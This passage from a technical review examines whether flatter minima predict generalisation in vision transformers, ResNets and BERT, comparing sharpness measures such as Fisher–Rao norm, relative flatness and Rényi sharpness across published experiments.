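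Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small ViTs on CIFAR-10 to check whether ImageNet's size or incomplete training had caused the weak correlations. They kept only networks with a training error of 1% or less. Sharpness again fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks with the same augmentation. Within such groups of ResNets, sharper networks had clearly higher test error, but this relation did not hold when the groups were combined. The ViTs had no strong positive correlation even within a group, and some with the same error differed tenfold in sharpness.

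One of their experiments kept the learning rate fixed, but it used text instead of images. They examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one test of shifted text, the copies' errors ranged from about 45% to 95%. The correlations between sharpness and error on that test were all negative, from −0.09 to −0.58, so flatter models did no better there either, even with a fixed learning rate.

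A mathematical example from the same paper shows why no single measure may work for every dataset. In a linear model where each coefficient is the product of two weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose the solutions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit the training data. The first is flatter on the average-case measure (1 against 2), and the second on the worst-case measure (0.5 against 1). The average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, while the worst-case measure suits data where many inputs matter about equally.

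### When regularisation raises both sharpness and accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues controlled the training more tightly. For each of ten seeds, they started every version of a network from the same weights and used the same order of training images and the same learning rate, so differences in learning rate can't explain their results. The versions differed in their use of weight decay, augmentation or SAM. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for their ViT. For both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

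| Training of the ViT | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 0.22 | 347 | 61.0% | 54.8% |
| Weight decay | 0.33 | 423 | 61.3% | 55.1% |
| SAM | 1.58 | 1,459 | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Weight decay and SAM | 2.25 | 1,909 | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Augmentation | 22.8 | 38,466 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 22.4 | 18,413 | 66.8% | 60.5% |

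Augmentation made the ViT much sharper and more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images. SAM alone increased sharpness without improving accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues added SAM to augmentation, sharpness as measured by relative flatness halved, but accuracy fell by 5.6 points. So lower sharpness did not reliably mean higher accuracy for the ViT. Zou and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their digit experiment and found that sharper networks did worse.

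Some of the hundredfold increase in the Fisher–Rao norm may reflect how completely the two ViTs fitted their training data. The ViT without regularisation fitted all its training images, while the one with augmentation fitted only about 74% of them. A network that is confident and correct on every training image has very small gradients, and therefore a small Fisher–Rao norm.

This problem is smaller in a comparison of two ResNet-18s that both fitted every training image. SAM raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.03 to 0.11, test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%, and accuracy on corrupted images from 58.6% to 66.3%. Stronger SAM raised the norm further, to 8.7 with ρ = 0.25 and 14.8 with ρ = 0.5, while test accuracy rose to 83.5% and then fell to 62.9%. With ρ = 0.0025, the network was slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than without SAM.

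Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. Moving the rings closer together made the trained networks sharper, although they all still classified every test point correctly. A narrow gap between classes can therefore produce a sharp minimum without any overfitting.

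They also describe a VGG-19 trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset of 200 ImageNet classes, for which flatness went with higher test accuracy. Augmentation made this network about 60 times as sharp, measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, and lowered its test accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%. But even here the sharper network did better under distribution shift, with accuracy on corrupted images rising from 39.1% to 42.4%.

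### Newer measures of sharpness

Several researchers have responded to the weak correlations by proposing better measures of sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues report that geodesic sharpness, their measure that removes the symmetries of attention, correlates strongly with generalisation in transformers for both images and text. This suggests that the symmetries had hidden a real relation. The learning rate still has an influence, however, so the correlation may not be causal.

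Most of the other proposals, including the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues proposed in *Flatness After All?*, aim to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference in performance between training and test data from the same source. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with very strong SAM, the gap was 1.6 points, compared with 28 without SAM, but the model was 9 points less accurate.

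Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, proposed measuring how unevenly curvature is spread over the Hessian's eigenvalues. They divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get shares p_i, then compute

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …)

where α is a positive number other than 1 that determines how much weight large eigenvalues get. A Hessian with a single non-zero eigenvalue has a Rényi sharpness of 0, the highest possible value. One with 1,000 equal eigenvalues has a value of about −6.9. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number changes nothing, so rescaling a ReLU layer against its neighbours leaves that layer's value unchanged.

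They tested this measure on ResNets and a small ViT trained on CIFAR-10, and on ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It had a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than the six other measures they tried. But their plots use the α that gave the highest correlation, which inflates the result. They also worked out a rule for choosing α from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and it agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. None of these correlations were measured on out-of-distribution data.

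Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapted relative flatness to the last layer of a CNN. For each image, their formula multiplies together the size of the classifier's weights, the size of the image's pooled features, and the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities. It gives the curvature of the last layer exactly, without the random vectors that Hutchinson's estimator needs.

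Across 84 versions of a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the sharpness measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the generalisation gap. The correlation was only 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. The ResNet-18s also differed in optimiser and learning rate. SGD gave flatter minima and smaller gaps than AdamW, which could account for part of the 0.76 correlation.

Taleghani and colleagues also trained 20 ResNet-18s with each of four kinds of augmentation.

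| Augmentation | Average sharpness | Test accuracy | Average gap | Correlation of sharpness with the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.51 | 73.5% | 0.265 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 4.33 | 82.1% | 0.179 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 82.2% | 0.178 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 80.6% | 0.194 | 0.73 |

Among networks trained with the same augmentation, sharper ones had larger gaps. But all three kinds of augmentation made the networks sharper on average while shrinking the gap. Sharpness could therefore help someone choose between several runs of one recipe, but using it to compare recipes would wrongly favour the one without augmentation. These results agree with the ResNet-18 results of Andriushchenko and colleagues. They matter for ViTs because ViT recipes usually include strong augmentation.

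### Transfer to new classes

There is less evidence on whether sharpness predicts accuracy for new classes than for altered images of the ImageNet classes. The relevant minimum also depends on how the network is adapted to the new dataset. A linear probe leaves the ImageNet weights unchanged, so only the sharpness of the ImageNet minimum could explain a difference in the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning moves the network to a new minimum with its own sharpness.

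The newer studies mostly measured or changed the second minimum, which the model reaches during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1K and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. It reached 88.3% accuracy with SGD, 89.4% with SAM and 89.6% with a method that penalises an approximation to Rényi sharpness. SAM can therefore help a ViT adapt to new classes, but these results don't show whether a flatter ImageNet minimum would have been a better starting point.

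Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and which layers were frozen. Sharper networks tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.68. The sharpest networks were trained with every layer frozen except the classifier. Freezing those layers limits what a network can learn about the new images, so it could both lower accuracy and raise sharpness without sharpness causing the lower accuracy.

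Taleghani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which flatness predicted transfer better than pretraining loss did. That work is closer to the case of ImageNet networks, but it doesn't show that ConvNeXt beat the ViT on VTAB because its minimum was flatter. Feature geometry could instead explain the result, since measures of it predicted differences between two sets of ImageNet weights for the same CNN.

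### Ranking ViTs against CNNs

Andriushchenko and colleagues came closest to testing the two architectures side by side, using 400 CIFAR-10 networks. They calculated the correlations between sharpness and error separately for ResNets and ViTs, but their results show that the relation can differ between the two.

| Correlation of ordinary, non-adaptive sharpness with | ResNet-18 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
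| Error on CIFAR-10 | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Error on CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.04 to 0.24 | −0.63 to −0.14 |

Each range covers 16 combinations of measure and perturbation size. With all 16, sharper ResNets had slightly higher error and sharper ViTs had lower error. Someone who learned from ResNets that sharpness is harmful would therefore rank these ViTs in the wrong order. Even if a ViT's sharpness is measured correctly, a high value is not enough to conclude that the ViT will generalise worse than a ResNet.

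Mason-Williams and colleagues advise against comparing sharpness between architectures, and their results show that such comparisons can mislead. Without regularisation, their ViT was sharper than ResNet-18 and less accurate on ordinary and corrupted images, which fits the sharpness hypothesis. But the ViT trained with augmentation had almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy as the ResNet-18 trained without it, at 72.4% and 72.0%. The ViT's Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of sharpness, was about 700 times as high, yet the ViT scored 64.1% on corrupted images and the ResNet-18 scored 58.6%. Augmentation may explain the ViT's lead, which it had despite being much sharper.
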